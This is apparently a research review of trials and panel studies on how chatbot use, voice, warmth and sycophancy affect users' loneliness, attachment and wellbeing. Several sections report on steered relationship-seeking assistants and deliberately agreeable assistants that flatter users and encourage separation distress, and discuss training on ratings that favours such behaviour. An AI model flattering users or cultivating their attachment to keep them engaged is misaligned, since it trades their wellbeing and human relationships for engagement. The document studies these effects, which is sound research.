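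This can produce an apparent effect where none exists, as an invented example shows. Suppose neither voice nor time spent talking affects loneliness. A hundred people use text and a hundred use voice. In each group, half have an ordinary month and half have a hard one, perhaps because a relationship ends. People having a hard month finish it lonelier and talk to the chatbot two minutes longer each day. Everyone also talks two minutes longer each day by voice than they would by text.

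| | Daily minutes by text | Daily minutes by voice | Final loneliness in either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people with an ordinary month | 4 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 50 people with a hard month | 6 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Average of all 100 | 5 | 7 | 2.5 |

A researcher who compares everyone assigned to text with everyone assigned to voice finds an average loneliness of 2.5 in both groups and correctly concludes that voice makes no difference.

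Now the researcher holds time constant by looking only at people who talked for six minutes a day. The text users in this group all had a hard month and score 3.0 on loneliness, while the voice users all had an ordinary month and score 2.0. Voice therefore seems to reduce loneliness by one point.

A regression makes the same mistake with the whole sample. This equation fits everyone in the example perfectly:

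loneliness = 0.5 × daily minutes − 1 × voice,

where "voice" is 1 for voice users and 0 for text users. The researcher would conclude that each daily minute adds half a point of loneliness and that voice removes a point. Both conclusions are false, because the hard month caused the loneliness and some of the extra minutes.

The example can also produce an advantage for voice that fades with heavy use. If each group also included ten very talkative people, all with a loneliness score of 3.0, who talk for 15 minutes a day in either mode, text and voice users would be equally lonely at 15 minutes. The researcher would then report that voice helps at 6 minutes a day but not at 15, which closely resembles the March 2025 finding.

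The real distortion was probably much smaller than a full point. In a simple regression like this one, a voice with no effect appears to lower loneliness by the extra minutes of use it brings times the loneliness associated with each minute. The gap between text and engaging voice was 1.81 minutes. If each minute were associated with 0.05 points more loneliness for unrelated reasons, the false benefit would be about 0.09 points on the four-point scale.

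Holding time constant can also hide a harm. Suppose an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, which leaves them less time for friends. A researcher who compares voice and text at equal usage would miss this harm, because the voice causes it by increasing usage. A company deciding whether to offer the voice needs to know its whole effect, including any effect on how long people talk.

Researchers can safely adjust for things the treatment could not have changed, such as age or loneliness before the trial. But participants first answered the questions about emotional dependence after a week of use, presumably because the questions make little sense to someone who has not yet used the chatbot. The treatment could therefore already have changed their first scores. If a voice made people dependent in the first week and their scores then stayed level, adjusting for the first score would hide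 the effect.

Time was also difficult to measure. Fang and colleagues used rules of thumb to estimate how long text users spent on the chatbot, citing *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), the companion paper on OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT use. A log of typed messages does not show whether someone spent the gap between two messages thinking about the reply or doing something else. The text group's average was below the required five minutes, which could mean that people stopped early or that the estimates were too low. A text user and a voice user with the same recorded time may therefore have spent different amounts of time with the chatbot.

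### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In the later version, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse. The chatbot could have harmed them, or people who were already doing worse could have used it more. Something else, such as losing a job, could also have given people both more free time and more reasons to be unhappy. Researchers call such a common cause a confounder. In the invented example, the hard month was a confounder that made the chatbot look harmful when it had no effect.

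According to the passage quoted in Forbes' *Emerging Research Reveals Psychosocial Twists About AI Chatbots And Human Minds*, Fang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier or socialised less at the start did not spend more time with the chatbot. This suggests that heavy use was not simply a result of earlier loneliness. But it does not rule out traits that the questionnaires did not measure, or confounders that arose during the trial, such as a bad second week for someone who was content on the first day.

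The link between time spent using ChatGPT and problematic use may also come partly from the questionnaire. People who feel unable to cut down score higher on it, and they are likely to use ChatGPT for longer. The two measures would then partly reflect the same behaviour, and the link between them would not show that longer use causes distress.

Fang and colleagues found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it. Trust might make people dependent, but people might also come to trust something they already rely on. OpenAI acknowledged in March that the trial could not establish causation for personal characteristics like these.

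Because participants were assigned to groups, the trial offers a little evidence about the effect of time spent with the chatbot that does not depend on who chose to talk more. The engaging voice led people to spend about 40% longer with the chatbot each day, according to recorded usage, but their outcomes were not significantly worse. If an extra two minutes a day were very harmful, this group should have had worse outcomes, unless something about the voice helped them enough to make up for it. The difference in time was too small to show what an extra hour would do.

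To learn how longer use affects people, researchers would have to assign how long participants use AI, for example by asking some to talk for five minutes and others for thirty, or take AI away from people who already use it. A trial described later in this report did the latter.

### Differences in conversation without differences in people

Text conversations contained more signs of emotion than voice conversations, from both users and the model. This is surprising if one expects voice to make conversations more intimate. In the Forbes column, Lance Eliot suggested that people are used to typing freely and may worry that others will overhear them speak. The researchers counted the signs of emotion with automatic classifiers, which OpenAI warned could miss nuances, so the difference may also reflect how well the classifiers worked for each mode.

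An auditor who compared such conversations before release could have found these differences and reasonably expected text users to become more attached, but the questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. This supports the argument that scoring outputs cannot establish how a model affects people.

### No group without a chatbot

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, and the researchers used text as the control condition. They could therefore learn whether voice was better or worse than text, but not whether either was better than not using ChatGPT.

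Measuring how the chatbot affected loneliness would require a comparable group that went without the chatbot. If loneliness had fallen by 0.2 points in all nine groups, the chatbot might have comforted people, or they might have felt better because spring had arrived or because they enjoyed taking part in a study. The chatbot could even have done harm, if loneliness would have fallen by 0.3 points without it.

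In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a control group, playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

This trial is better evidence on whether a chatbot harms people's social lives than any comparison of text with voice, but it was small. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of around *d* = 0.4 or more. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The trial did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so this second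 finding has the same weakness as the link between heavy use and worse outcomes.

### A change in whom people want to talk to

A trial can also miss an effect because it measures the wrong outcome. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used data from the same 981 people to examine whether they would prefer to discuss personal matters with a human or an AI. Over the 28 days, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

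None of the four original outcomes measured this change. A person can have as many friends as before and feel no lonelier, but become more inclined to take a problem to a chatbot. The shift might be an early sign that AI will replace some human contact, or people may have found the chatbot more useful than they expected. Four weeks of data on stated preferences do not show whether anyone later confided less in friends.

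Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments in which people first chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation by text message. People rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had first chosen a human. The human was another participant, so the experiments compared AI with a well-meaning stranger rather than a friend.

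These results complicate the use of trials that assign people to a chatbot. Outside trials, many people choose to confide in an AI, and Shi and colleagues found that choosing to do so changes the experience. An average over people who were told to talk about personal matters may be a poor guide to the effect on those who seek out such conversations every night. One solution is to record people's preferences before assigning them, as Shi and colleagues did in the shorter experiments, and to report the effect separately for each preference.

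### What five minutes a day leaves untested

On average, a text user spent about two hours with ChatGPT over the whole trial, and a user of the engaging voice spent just under three. Someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day reaches either total within three days. The trial therefore tested light, regular use, and its lack of significant effects is not evidence that much heavier use is harmless.

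The users of most concern may also be rare. OpenAI's separate analysis of the live platform (covered in a later section) found that only a small number of heavy voice users often had emotional conversations. A sample of 981 paid volunteers may include few people like them, and any harm to those few would barely change a trial group's average.

Participants were paid and instructed to use ChatGPT, which further limits what can be learned from the trial about dependence. They had a reason to return other than need, and nobody took the chatbot away to see how they would react. The trial also covered only adults. OpenAI noted that meaningful changes in behaviour and wellbeing might take longer than four weeks to observe, and that users of other chatbots might have different experiences.

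## Two trials that changed how warm or agreeable the assistant was

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, which made it hard to separate the effects of use from the traits of heavy users. Two other trials fixed the number of conversations in advance. Participants in both used text, and the researchers varied the assistant's warmth in one trial and its readiness to agree in the other. Both teams found effects on users, though most were small.

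The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the warmth trial with the University of Oxford in the spring of 2025. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which varied how "relationship-seeking" the assistant was. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had life experiences and acts as though it is invested in the user. If a user mentions a bad day at work, it might reply that it has been worrying about them since yesterday. An assistant at the opposite extreme might list ways to deal with a difficult manager.

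### Steering vectors

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + *λ* × steering vector.

The multiplier *λ* (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added to the activations. Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector for warmth was (0.4, 0.2, −0.1). At *λ* = 0.5 the model would continue from (2.2, −0.9, 0.45), and at *λ* = −1 from (1.6, −1.2, 0.6). At *λ* = 0 it would behave as usual.

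One way to find such a vector is to record the activations when a model shows a trait and when it does not, and take the difference. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes this method for traits such as sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues instead trained their vector on nearly 16,000 examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. For each pair, the training procedure calculated a margin:

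margin = log(*P*′(warm) / *P*(warm)) − log(*P*′(cold) / *P*(cold)),

where *P* is the probability of a reply from the ordinary model and *P*′ is its probability from the steered one. If steering doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the margin is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.4. The procedure adjusted the vector so that adding it made the margin large and subtracting it made the margin strongly negative. One vector could therefore make the model either warmer or colder. The model itself, Llama-3.1-70B, stayed the same.

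The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can override such instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of style, such as "act more like a tool", models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, at steering strengths slightly beyond those used in the trial.

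Steering does not always work this well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that later research dampened early optimism about it, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites small average effects and low reliability on several sets of test questions. Kirk and colleagues therefore had 297 people rate the steered model before the trial. Perceived warmth rose steadily from *λ* = −1 to *λ* = 1, and the replies stayed coherent.

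As a side effect, the vector also made the model more agreeable. As the researchers raised *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial therefore cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

### One conversation or twenty

Kirk and colleagues ran two studies with adults from the same pool, chosen to resemble the UK population. In the month-long study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the single-session study, 1,506 people talked to it on one day and answered more questions about a month later, with no conversations in between.

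Within each study, chance decided three things:

- **Warmth:** *λ* was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. This is the dose, meaning how strongly the assistant showed the behaviour under study.
- **Topic:** people discussed either their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and picked subjects from a menu.
- **Memory:** the assistant either received summaries of the person's earlier conversations or started afresh each time.

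Attrition in the month-long study was much lower than in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last one, and dropout rates were similar in every condition.

Together, the two studies offer the most direct available comparison of one-off and repeated use. However, people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, and those willing to commit to a month may have been different to begin with.

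### How the appeal of warmth faded

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the assistant was. In the first session, the warm assistants (those with *λ* above zero) scored 11 points higher for engagement than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

Kirk and colleagues attribute part of this change to habituation, a weakening response to something people meet repeatedly. But habituation explains only about half of it, because people also came to appreciate the cold assistants more. Ratings of the warm assistants fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold assistants rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points.

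Warm and cold assistants were rated almost equally helpful throughout the month. Emotional topics, like warmth, lost their early appeal. People who discussed their personal lives initially found the assistant more engaging than those who discussed policy did, but over the whole month the two groups found it about equally engaging, and the personal group found it 4 points less helpful.

Memory had no effect on any of these ratings, even though people clearly noticed it. When asked if the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose assistant had memory averaged 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those whose assistant did not. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13 points higher on this question, so warmth could also create an impression of memory. This trial therefore does not support the idea that memory makes an assistant more appealing,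 at least over a month of short conversations.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an activity, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but someone may open a social media app more and more often while enjoying it less each time.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings of engagement and likeability. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad because their conversations with the AI were over for the week. The table compares all the warm assistants with all the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

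| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |
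| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Growing attachment after the excitement fades is not necessarily a bad sign, since it also happens in good marriages. Kirk and colleagues were concerned because the feeling of being understood, the more rewarding part of the relationship, weakened as sadness at parting grew.

These changes were small. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on average. Warmth added 0.61 points a week for each unit of *λ*, so the gap between the warmest and coldest assistants widened by less than 4 points between the first Friday and the last. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the assistant, so it may reflect a reaction to the ending more than an attachment that had built up steadily. Some people may also have been sad that a pleasant paid task was over, but that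 cannot explain why users of warm assistants were sadder, because the task ended for everyone.

Sadness at an ending is also weak evidence of dependence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, which found that the studies did not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In classic attachment theory, distress at separation is one of four signs of a bond, along with wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when upset, and treating them as a secure base for exploring the world. Problematic use requires further signs, such as losing control of the habit or continuing despite harm. Kirk and colleagues did ask whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions or had acted on its advice, but warmth raised the score for these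 questions by less than 3 points.

To observe behaviour as well, the researchers told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and these people had reported much more separation distress than the rest. The share who said goodbye did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold assistants, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% of people who said goodbye to the other versions.

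To look for individuals at risk, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the assistant had gone up or down. The 23% who wanted it more while liking it less showed what the researchers called a signal of "dependency formation". A warm assistant produced one additional case for every 23 people, an increase of about 4 percentage points, and a warm assistant combined with emotional topics produced one for every 11. But the label is too strong for the measurement, because the sorting used only the direction of each trend. Someone whose enjoyment dipped slightly and whose sadness rose slightly was put in the same category as someone in real trouble.

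In the trial, people who felt sadder at parting were also more likely to want AI companionship in future. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, describes "self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress". The correlation does not establish such a loop, because people who had always been drawn to AI companions could be both sadder at parting and more likely to want companionship in future.

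### The dose curve

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at *λ* = 0.5 and were lower at *λ* = 1, so more warmth did not always make the assistant more appealing. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern with the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel around robots that look almost human. A program that talks about its childhood may put people off in a similar way.

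The researchers tested only five doses, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like the steered model at about *λ* = 0.28, which is closer to the most appealing dose than to any other they tested.

The curve also shows that testing only an extreme version of a behaviour can be misleading. Comparing only *λ* = 0 with *λ* = 1 would have missed the peak and underestimated how strongly people respond to moderate warmth.

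### Mood and health

People felt slightly better, by about 2.5 points, after talking to a warm assistant than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, which the researchers scored by combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The difference between warm and cold assistants was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health.

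Kirk and colleagues' null result is more informative than the one from the MIT and OpenAI trial, which could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Their trial was much larger, and the plausible range for the effect on emotional health was only −0.05 to 0.05. The average effect of warmth over the month was close to zero, though it could have affected a few vulnerable people considerably.

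The topic of conversation did have a very small effect. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended it with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who had discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, which provides a rough baseline, people who discussed personal matters were no better or worse off, while people who discussed policy were 0.09 standard deviations better off. (The paper's range for this figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on it, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something better for them. But the people who signed up for a whole month may also have differed from the single-session group in other ways.

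### What a single session missed

Several effects found in the month-long study were absent from the single-session study. A month after one conversation with a warm assistant, people were no more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. Warmth affected who said goodbye only in the month-long study. Beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted only after repeated use.

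The evidence on companionship is weaker than it looks because the two studies asked the question at different times. People in the month-long study answered it on their last day with the assistant, while people in the single-session study answered it about a month after their only conversation. That conversation might have had an effect that faded in the meantime, as the persuasive effect of GPT-4o's voice did within a week in OpenAI's experiment. To separate the effect of the number of conversations from that of the delay, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one session or twenty and question both groups the same length of time after their last session.

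The goodbye test avoids the problem of delay because both groups took it straight after talking to the assistant. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, or roughly 44% of people compared with 28%. The trial's strongest evidence for following people over time is that warmth became less appealing. The same participants gave ratings at every session, so differences between the two groups of volunteers cannot explain this decline.

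### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, isolated agreement from tone. The longest of their five experiments lasted three weeks and included 1,364 adults chosen to resemble the US population. Chance assigned each person to one of four groups:

- An agreeable assistant supported the user's views and reasoning.
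- A neutral assistant offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.
- A challenging assistant pointed out flaws and contradictions.
- A control group had no assistant and only completed surveys at the beginning and end.

All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and style. Because language models tend to agree with people anyway, the researchers used a second step to remove any remaining validation from the neutral assistant's replies. Each person with an assistant was meant to have twelve conversations, and about 84% completed them all. The assistant remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

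Participants discussed possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Flattery could do harm here, because the agreeable assistant would tend to support plans that a friend might object to.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their assistant and to people close to them. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of the agreeable assistant than for users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). Users of the agreeable assistant were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). But the time they spent with other people did not fall relative to the neutral group's.

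These effects are small. The researchers had chosen four main outcomes in advance, and the two groups did not differ significantly on three of them: how understood they felt by other people, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The fourth was the preference for AI advice. The researchers had registered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure.

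Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the agreeable assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI. With the agreeable assistant, this difference was only 0.13 points, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not the feeling of being understood, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

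The comparison with a neutral assistant also does not establish whether the agreeable assistant made people less satisfied with their social lives or the neutral one made them more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see a friend's point of view. The control group answered only the first and last surveys, so it cannot show how satisfaction changed from week to week.

Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that they felt slightly more understood, especially by the agreeable assistant. The topics may explain the difference, since half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy with an assistant that argued for a fixed position, but the two trials also used different models. Repeated use does not seem to lead inevitably to disappointment.

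### The same assistants in a single sitting

In another of the experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with each of the three assistants, in random order and without labels, and then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeable assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

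A developer who relied on this test would release the agreeable assistant, even though it was associated with lower social satisfaction in the three-week trial. The two measures conflict, but this does not show that anyone's preference changed, because different people took part in the two experiments and nobody chose between the assistants after three weeks. Such a choice would also be hard to interpret, since Li and colleagues point out that repeatedly choosing the same thing may reflect earlier exposure to it as well as an initial preference.

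A single session could also reveal a warning sign if researchers asked the right question. In a third experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or neutral assistant, then imagined discussing it with someone they trusted. After talking to the agreeable assistant, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). These effects are about as large as those in the three-week trial. The longer trial was still needed to learn whether people's actual social lives became less satisfying.

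### Do short-term ratings mislead developers?

Both teams draw a similar lesson for companies that train AI models. Developers commonly ask people which of several replies or conversations they prefer, then train models on those preferences. If warmth and agreement make the best impression at first, this process will favour them, whatever their later effects. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a Google paper by Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), calls the general problem "alignment myopia". *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for wellbeing, also argues that preferences from a single session overemphasise immediate comfort. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, fits this pattern.

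The argument combines two claims that need different remedies. One is that first impressions do not last. Kirk and colleagues' data partly support this, since the warm assistants' lead in engagement shrank but did not disappear. After twenty conversations, people still found them more engaging by 4 points, so a developer who waited a month would probably have made the same choice. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed after about a dozen more sessions, but habituation may level off long before that.

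The agreeable assistant's advantage, by contrast, lasted all three weeks. People rated it more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after using it.

Both trials more strongly support the other claim, that ratings of an assistant measure the wrong thing however late developers collect them. People gave good ratings to assistants that made them sadder to stop talking or less satisfied with their friends, and the ratings did not reflect these effects. Developers can fix this by measuring other outcomes, and the experiment with 592 people suggests that they could measure some of them on the first day.

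Choosing a bad long-term measure could make matters worse. Denton and colleagues describe how companies that recommend videos and posts moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value, but often defined that value as continued use. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, how often people return is a better measure of wanting than of liking, and a still weaker measure of benefit. A company that trained its assistant to maximise return visits might therefore favour the pattern that worried these researchers most. Denton and colleagues also warn against replacing people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for them. Someone may reasonably prefer a friendly assistant even if it does nothing for their health.

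It is much less clear whether developers are missing a serious harm. Neither team found that its warm or agreeable assistant worsened emotional wellbeing compared with the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a small effect can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product, and they found no sign that the effect was confined to people with few social ties or unusually high trust in AI. Their argument depends on the effect persisting or growing with further use. In their trial, the preference for AI advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks, but that is too short to show whether it would continue for a year.

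The MIT and OpenAI trial did not establish that ChatGPT caused more alarming outcomes such as social withdrawal and severe separation distress, though Denton and colleagues cite it as evidence for them. The warmth and sycophancy trials are better evidence that an assistant's manner can affect its users, and the effects in those trials were milder.

### Why the results may not carry over to voice or free use

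Both trials used typed conversation, so neither measured the effects of a warm voice. A sympathetic tone might make an assistant more appealing even if it never claims to have feelings, or it might make users uncomfortable with less warmth than it would take in text. Ibrahim and colleagues say that multimodal assistants need similar studies.

The fixed schedules made the comparisons fair but excluded much of what matters about dependence. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to the assistant for 100 to 200 minutes over the month, and they could not keep talking late into the night. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the researchers paid people to return, so those who grew bored had a financial reason to continue. Free use might produce stronger attachment in people who seek out long conversations, and almost none in people who would have stopped after two days.

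The topics were also unusual. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants discussed little else, and the researchers chose situations where flattery could do harm. An average user who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails would encounter such situations far less often. But 4% of the people who signed up for Kirk and colleagues' month-long study already used AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and twenty short conversations may not show how AI affects them.

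## People who already use AI: a year of observation and two weeks without it

The trials described so far gave people an assistant, told them how often to use it, and measured the first weeks of the new habit. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes, travel plans and help with awkward emails for three years may have stopped asking friends about these things long ago. Researchers would learn little about what those years had changed by assigning that person a few extra minutes of conversation a day.

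Researchers cannot randomly assign people to use AI for three years, and fewer and fewer adults have never used it. They can instead observe existing users for a year or more, or randomly assign some of them to stop using AI, though few people will give it up for long.

### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn ran a longitudinal survey of 2,149 adults from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, with four rounds of questions over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they asked participants how often they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for instance for companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each round, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social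 use.

People who felt more isolated in one round tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the following round.

The results differed for a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a more stable self-image, so a subtle effect would show up first in feelings of isolation. That is plausible, but only one of the two measures pointed to harm. Folk and Dunn also described their analyses as exploratory and urged caution about strong conclusions.

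Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes the danger of a spiral in which isolated people turn to AI companions, see other people less and become lonelier still. Loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other without producing such a spiral. If each extra point of loneliness leads to 0.2 points more chatbot use, and each extra point of use leads to 0.2 points more loneliness, one point of loneliness adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points after one full cycle and 0.0016 after the next. Average social use did not change significantly during the year Folk and Dunn studied, so most participants were probably not in a spiral, though a few might have been.

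### Differences between people and changes within a person

Researchers can misread panel data if they confuse lonely people with people who are becoming lonelier. The invented figures below show the difference. Each cell gives the days of social chatbot use in a month, followed by loneliness on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Personal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
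| Ana | 10 days, 6 | 14 days, 6 | 10 days, 7 | 10 days, 6 | 11 days, 6.25 |
| Ben | 2 days, 3 | 2 days, 3 | 6 days, 3 | 2 days, 4 | 3 days, 3.25 |

Ana uses chatbots more than Ben and is lonelier, but this difference between people could come from something lasting, such as shyness or living alone. A change within a person is a departure from their own average. Ana's use is three days above her average in round 2, and her loneliness is 0.75 points above her average in round 3. Ben follows the same pattern one round later. Shyness that stays the same all year cannot explain these changes.

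Researchers can separate the two with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, the method used in *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*. The model estimates a stable level for each person and analyses the departures from it:

loneliness now = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use + unexplained change.

A second equation predicts chatbot use in the same way. If *b* is above zero, people tend to become lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. The model needs at least three rounds of data, because two are too few to tell a person's stable level from a temporary change.

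This separation can make an apparent effect disappear. In *Beyond access*, a study of older adults in China, people whose use of technology was consistently narrower also had consistently more depressive symptoms. But once the researchers removed stable differences between people, a change in use no longer predicted a later change in symptoms (−0.01 standard deviations).

The time between survey rounds also matters. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six rounds. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual in the same round, but neither change predicted the other 6 or 12 months later. If people react to loneliness within days, surveys months apart will record both changes together and cannot show which came first.

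Even a good model of change within a person cannot rule out a confounder that also changes over time. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent, and found that these did not predict greater chatbot use. The listed events are therefore a less likely explanation, but an illness or a slowly fading friendship could still be responsible. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four rounds, and everyone reported their own use.

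### A year with companion chatbots

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants did not use chatbots socially. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented or customised characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. People for whom chatbots had been a larger part of daily life at the start now used them more for companionship (0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier intensity) and disclosed more about themselves (0.28).

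Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. But people who were still heavily engaged then had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for their wellbeing at the start. Each standard deviation of greater intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person, which in turn went with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives a very small indirect association between intensity of use and wellbeing, about −0.02.

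The order of events is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey. Chatbots may have replaced friends, or people who had lost friends may have kept using chatbots while others stopped. With only two surveys, the researchers could not separate stable differences between people from changes within a person. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing people's outcomes.

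Other panel studies have found more mixed results. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) followed 1,200 students in China through three surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but only if they had started with strong support from family and friends. Feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. Hu's model did not control for stable differences between students, so some of these links may reflect the kind of student who finds a chatbot supportive.

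Uses that seem practical may also be connected with loneliness. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and linked asking questions and seeking advice to greater loneliness, and through it to lower wellbeing. People may be asking a chatbot practical questions that they would otherwise have asked a colleague or a parent.

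### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility by taking AI away. Between May and July 2026, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had held an account for at least a month. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. In Dolan (2026), *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, lead researcher Dora Zhao says that many earlier experiments looked at what happens when people start using AI. Her team wanted to study sustained use.

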